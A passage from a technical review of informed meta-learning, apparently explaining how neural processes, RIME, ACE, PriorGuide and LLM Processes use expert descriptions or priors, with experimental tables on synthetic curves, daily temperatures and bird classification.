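Bayes' rule implies this for an ideal learner. Once the description fixes the frequency, how often that frequency came up in training no longer matters. Only the slope and height remain uncertain, and their distributions had not changed. A real network must also have learned to draw a curve with that frequency, and it had limited practice with high frequencies, since those above 4 make up about 2% of the training environment but 16% of the test environment. The informed network nevertheless kept its advantage for frequencies beyond those it had trained on.

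A frequency of 5 differs from a frequency of 4 only in degree, so the network could extend a pattern it already knew. An unfamiliar kind of description is a harder test. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that if people still describe tasks in the same way, a description with a new meaning must refer to a function unlike those in training, so the learner faces a new description and a new kind of task at once.

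#### Daily temperatures

The experiment on real data used temperatures from a weather station in Aleknagik, Alaska. Each task was one day, with 507 days for training and 110 for testing. The network received at most a few measurements from early in the day and predicted the temperature over all 24 hours. One version also received the day's minimum and maximum temperatures, and another received a two-sentence forecast. In this experiment, the knowledge vector adjusted the settings of the network that processed the data, instead of being added to the data vector.

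| Measurements | Improvement with minimum and maximum | Improvement with text forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.5% | 60.7% |
| 1 | 21.1% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 11.1% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 1.1% |

The figures are relative improvements in log-likelihood over the same network without a description. For predictions with no measurements, the paper's main text gives 57.7% and 48.1%, but its table gives 63.5% and 60.7%. The table's standard errors, 1.8 and 3.0 points, are too small to explain the difference. The percentages also depend on the unit of measurement. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit would subtract about 0.59 from the log-likelihood of every measurement, which would change the percentages even though the predictions were equally good.

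The descriptions were more accurate than any real forecast could be. Nobody knows a day's exact minimum and maximum temperatures in advance, and the language model GPT-4 wrote the text forecasts from the temperatures the station later recorded. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did this deliberately, because errors in real forecasts would make it harder for the network to learn what the words mean. The experiment tests whether the network can use accurate text, but it doesn't show how well the network would perform if the expert were sometimes wrong.

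Even the exact minimum and maximum acted only as strong hints, so a predicted curve could still go outside them. An engineer could build a model that prevents this.

#### Bird species

The third experiment used the same collection of bird photographs as the benchmark study by Chen, Wang and colleagues. The network trained on 100 species and then had to tell apart five new ones. The researchers tried three kinds of description: a list of 312 attributes such as feather colour, an average of captions people had written for individual photographs, and a short text GPT-4 wrote from five of those captions. The table shows the accuracy.

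| Photographs per species | No description | Attributes | Human captions | GPT-4 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 87.5% | 87.4% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 82.2% | 88.1% | 89.1% | 85.1% |
| 5 | 88.1% | 88.5% | 89.6% | 88.9% |
| 10 | 88.5% | 88.5% | 89.6% | 89.0% |

Descriptions raised accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points when the learner had one photograph per species, but by at most about 1 point when it had ten. The attributes alone were more useful than one photograph alone.

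However, the attribute lists and averaged captions summarise the dataset's own images, about 59 per species, and contain more visual detail than an ornithologist would usually write down. The GPT-4 text is closer to a field guide entry. Without photographs, it led to much lower accuracy, though still well above the 20% expected from guessing.

The images and the text also passed through CLIP, a network pretrained to match pictures with captions, so the system did not have to learn what "a long orange beak" looks like from the 100 training species. A field without such a network would probably need many more tasks with descriptions.

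### When descriptions make predictions worse

#### Too few described tasks

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the artificial curves again to find out how many described tasks the network needs. They trained three versions of it. The descriptions for the first always gave the frequency, those for the second gave either the slope or the frequency, and those for the third gave any one of the three parameters. All three received the frequency in testing. The table shows the average improvement over a network without descriptions.

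| Training tasks | Trained on frequency only | Trained on slope or frequency | Trained on slope, frequency or height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 83.5% | 67.5% | 57.5% |
| 100 | 79.1% | 54.7% | 26.5% |
| 50 | 39.7% | 6.7% | 8.1% |
| 25 | −8.5% | −18.7% | −5.6% |

With 25 training tasks, every version did worse with the description than an ordinary neural process did without one. The researchers call this "knowledge overfitting". More varied descriptions also needed more training tasks. If each description gives one of three parameters at random, a learner trained on 100 tasks sees only about 33 descriptions that give the frequency.

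Ordinary language can convey far more than three parameters, but few experts would have time to describe hundreds of tasks. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that language models could write the descriptions. The network would then learn how a language model describes a task, which may differ from how a doctor would describe it. They also advise comparing the network with an uninformed one on held-out tasks, which would reveal knowledge overfitting before anyone relied on the system.

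#### Descriptions that acquire a second meaning

Adding tasks does not help if all of them share a misleading pattern. In another experiment, each curve was defined only by a slope and a frequency, and its description gave one of the two. The researchers trained networks in six environments with different correlations between slope and frequency, then tested them on curves where the two were independent. The table shows the log-likelihood when the networks were given no examples, where higher is better.

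| Correlation in training | With description | Without description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −139 | −209 |
| 0.21 | −174 | −197 |
| 0.42 | −266 | −222 |
| 0.64 | −356 | −214 |
| 0.85 | −796 | −322 |
| 0.99 | −1,367 | −411 |

A short calculation shows that, at a correlation of 0.99, training curves with a frequency of 5 had a slope of about 1.4, give or take 0.14. A network given that frequency could therefore predict the slope almost exactly in training. In testing, the slope averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1, whatever the frequency, so the network made confident but wrong predictions for most curves.

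Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this overfitting to the correlation, but an ideal Bayesian learner for the same training environment would draw the same conclusion, because it is correct in that environment. This result does not contradict their theorem, which concerns an average over that environment.

With a correlation of 0.64, a single example made the description useful again. The log-likelihood was −108 with the description and −160 without it. With a correlation of 0.99, the description was still slightly harmful after 15 examples.

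An expert who gives the frequency means only the frequency, but the network may infer more, because it learns what the statement implies from the training tasks. Its interpretation of expert knowledge therefore depends on those tasks, just as its learned prior does. In medicine, if every training hospital with older patients also used lower doses, the network would learn to associate the description "older patients" with low doses. A doctor who noticed this could ask for training tasks in which age and dose vary separately, but only before meta-training.

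### Telling the learner what to ignore

A description can also do harm when it has nothing to do with the misleading pattern. McConnell (2025), in *Meta Learning not to Learn*, constructed an artificial example of this. The network has to predict whether *y* is 0 or 1, for instance whether a patient is healthy or ill, from two measurements:

$$x_1=b+3y-z+\text{large noise},\qquad x_2=b+3y+z+\text{small noise}.$$

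The offset *b* differs between tasks, and the description gives its value. The nuisance *z* could be a mark that a scanner leaves on an image. In training, *z* averages 0.5 for ill patients and −0.5 for healthy ones. In the test environment, it averages −0.9 for ill patients and 0.9 for healthy ones.

Adding *x*₁ and *x*₂ cancels the nuisance, and the sum minus 2*b* averages 6 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones in both environments. But *x*₂ alone is an easy shortcut because it has so little noise. In training, *x*₂ − *b* averages 3.5 for ill patients and −0.5 for healthy ones, but in the test environment the averages are 2.1 and 0.9. Knowing *b* makes the shortcut clearer, so the network relies on it more.

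McConnell's method, RIME, lets the designer name a nuisance, *z*, that the network should not use. It gives more weight to training examples in which *y* and *z* do not follow their usual pattern, until the two are no longer related. It also transforms the measurements before the prediction. A second network, the critic, estimates how much the result still reveals about *z*, and training penalises that amount. The designer must supply *z* for the training tasks, but not for new ones.

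The table shows the loss in the test environment, where lower is better.

| Examples | Neural process | Informed neural process | RIME without description | RIME with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 205 | 288 | 43.8 | 40.8 |
| 10 | 162 | 154 | 43.9 | 41.2 |
| 100 | 143 | 105 | 43.9 | 41.2 |

Giving the informed neural process *b* raised its loss from 205 to 288 with three examples, but helped with ten or more. RIME had a much lower loss throughout, and the description helped it a little even with few examples, provided the critic also received the description. When the critic did not, the description raised RIME's loss with three examples from 43.8 to 51.5.

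RIME is a poor choice if the environment stays the same. In the training environment, its loss with three examples and a description was 16.9, compared with −104 for the informed neural process, because RIME does not use a shortcut that works there. A hospital would have to judge whether the scanner marks are likely to change. The evidence also comes only from artificial data with one known nuisance. The designer names the nuisance before training, so the instruction to ignore it applies to all later tasks, much like a constraint in the architecture.

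### When the expert can write down a model

If the expert can state the form of the function, a model doesn't need to learn what a description means. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compared their network on the artificial curves with exact Bayesian regression, which used the true formula, noise level and ranges of the three parameters. When the description gave a parameter's value, they fixed the parameter at that value and estimated the others.

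The exact model predicted better, both with and without descriptions, but it took 8.6 seconds per task, compared with less than 0.004 for the network. Since the network took about 20 minutes to train, it saves computing time overall after roughly 140 tasks. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend the exact model whenever one is available, and see informed meta-learning as an option when nobody knows the formula or when the knowledge exists only as text.

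### Supplying a prior at run time

Some experts can't write a full model but can say which values of an important quantity are plausible. *Amortized Probabilistic Conditioning for Optimization, Simulation and Inference* (Chang, Loka and colleagues, 2024) presents the Amortized Conditioning Engine (ACE), which is designed to accept such beliefs. The user draws a histogram for each quantity, for instance putting 70% of the probability on drug effects between 1 and 2. A small network turns each histogram into a vector, which ACE's transformer processes together with the context examples.

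To teach the network what a histogram means, a program repeats the following steps:

1. It draws a random prior for each quantity, from a family that includes uniform distributions and mixtures of normal ones.
2. It draws the quantity's true value from that prior.
3. It generates data from the true values.
4. It gives the network the histograms and some of the data, and the network predicts the rest of the data and the true values.

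By the earlier derivation, the ideal output is the Bayesian posterior under the user's prior, so further training tasks do not dilute the user's belief. That prior is also less likely to take on a second meaning than the knowledge given to the informed neural process, because the program draws each true value from its own histogram.

ACE can only accept beliefs about quantities that its developers defined before training. Users also have to state their beliefs about each quantity separately, so a doctor could give a histogram for each but couldn't express that a strong effect would make side effects more likely. As with any amortised network, ACE's results are also less certain to be ideal for priors unlike those in training.

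*PriorGuide* (2025) removes the need to train on many priors. It starts from a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise step by step into a sample, here a set of parameter values that could have produced the data. The developers train this model under one fixed prior. In principle, Bayes' rule then shows how to replace that prior:

$$p_{\text{new}}(f\mid C)\ \propto\ p(f\mid C)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(f)}{p(f)}.$$

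In the three-curve environment, suppose the expert gives waves a probability of 80%, and lines and cubics 10% each. Multiplying the wave's 9% by 80/9 and correcting the other two in the same way gives exactly these probabilities after the three uninformative points. PriorGuide corrects towards the new prior while the diffusion model is producing its sample, without retraining the model. In the reported experiments, its results were more accurate than the unadjusted model's in every scenario. It also did better than ACE in most of them, especially when the new prior was strong. PriorGuide accepts beliefs that link several quantities, such as the doctor's belief about effects and side effects.

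This is an exception to the narrow reading of the claim, because an expert can change the prior of a finished network that never trained on descriptions. The method requires a network that estimates parameters with a known meaning under a known training prior. A network trained on internet photographs has neither. The formula also cannot restore a solution that had zero probability in training, and it multiplies any error the network makes about rare solutions. If the network had given the wave 4% instead of 9%, and the line 95%, the wave's corrected probability would be about 63% instead of 80%.

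### Language models that receive data and advice

A large language model already has some grasp of what an expert's words mean, so it may not need hundreds of described tasks. *LLM Processes* (2024) defines a way to use one as a meta-learner through in-context learning. The input contains the known data points as numbers, the expert's text and the inputs at which the user wants predictions. Sampling the model's answers gives a joint distribution over the unknown values,

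$$p_{\text{LLM}}(y_1^*,\dots,y_N^*\mid x_1^*,\dots,x_N^*,C,K),$$

and changing the text changes the distribution. A meteorologist could add "a cold front arrives in the evening" to the morning's temperatures without anyone having trained a network on weather forecasts.

This distribution may reflect useful prior knowledge that the model picked up from its training text, or it may just be a convenient mathematical object whose accuracy researchers have to test. The second interpretation makes fewer assumptions, since a model can produce a plausible curve without having that knowledge.

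Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that a language model may add unwanted biases of its own, and that it has to process numbers as pieces of text, which can limit dataset size and accuracy. When they wrote, this work had mostly covered single time series. Generating each number piece by piece is also laborious. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026), as its title indicates, looks for a way to obtain the distribution without doing so.

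*TabICLv2* (2026) reports that language models adapted to tables are promising, but do worse than networks designed for tables when there is enough training data. An expert may therefore have to choose between a language model that accepts written advice and a specialised network that makes better use of the data. The language model could be the better choice when there are very few patients and a lot of relevant knowledge.

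Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also propose combining the approaches by fine-tuning a language model on described tasks or including some of those tasks in its input. The model would start with the ordinary meaning of the expert's words and adjust it to the field. But if older patients always received lower doses in those tasks, the model could still learn that "older patients" implies a low dose.
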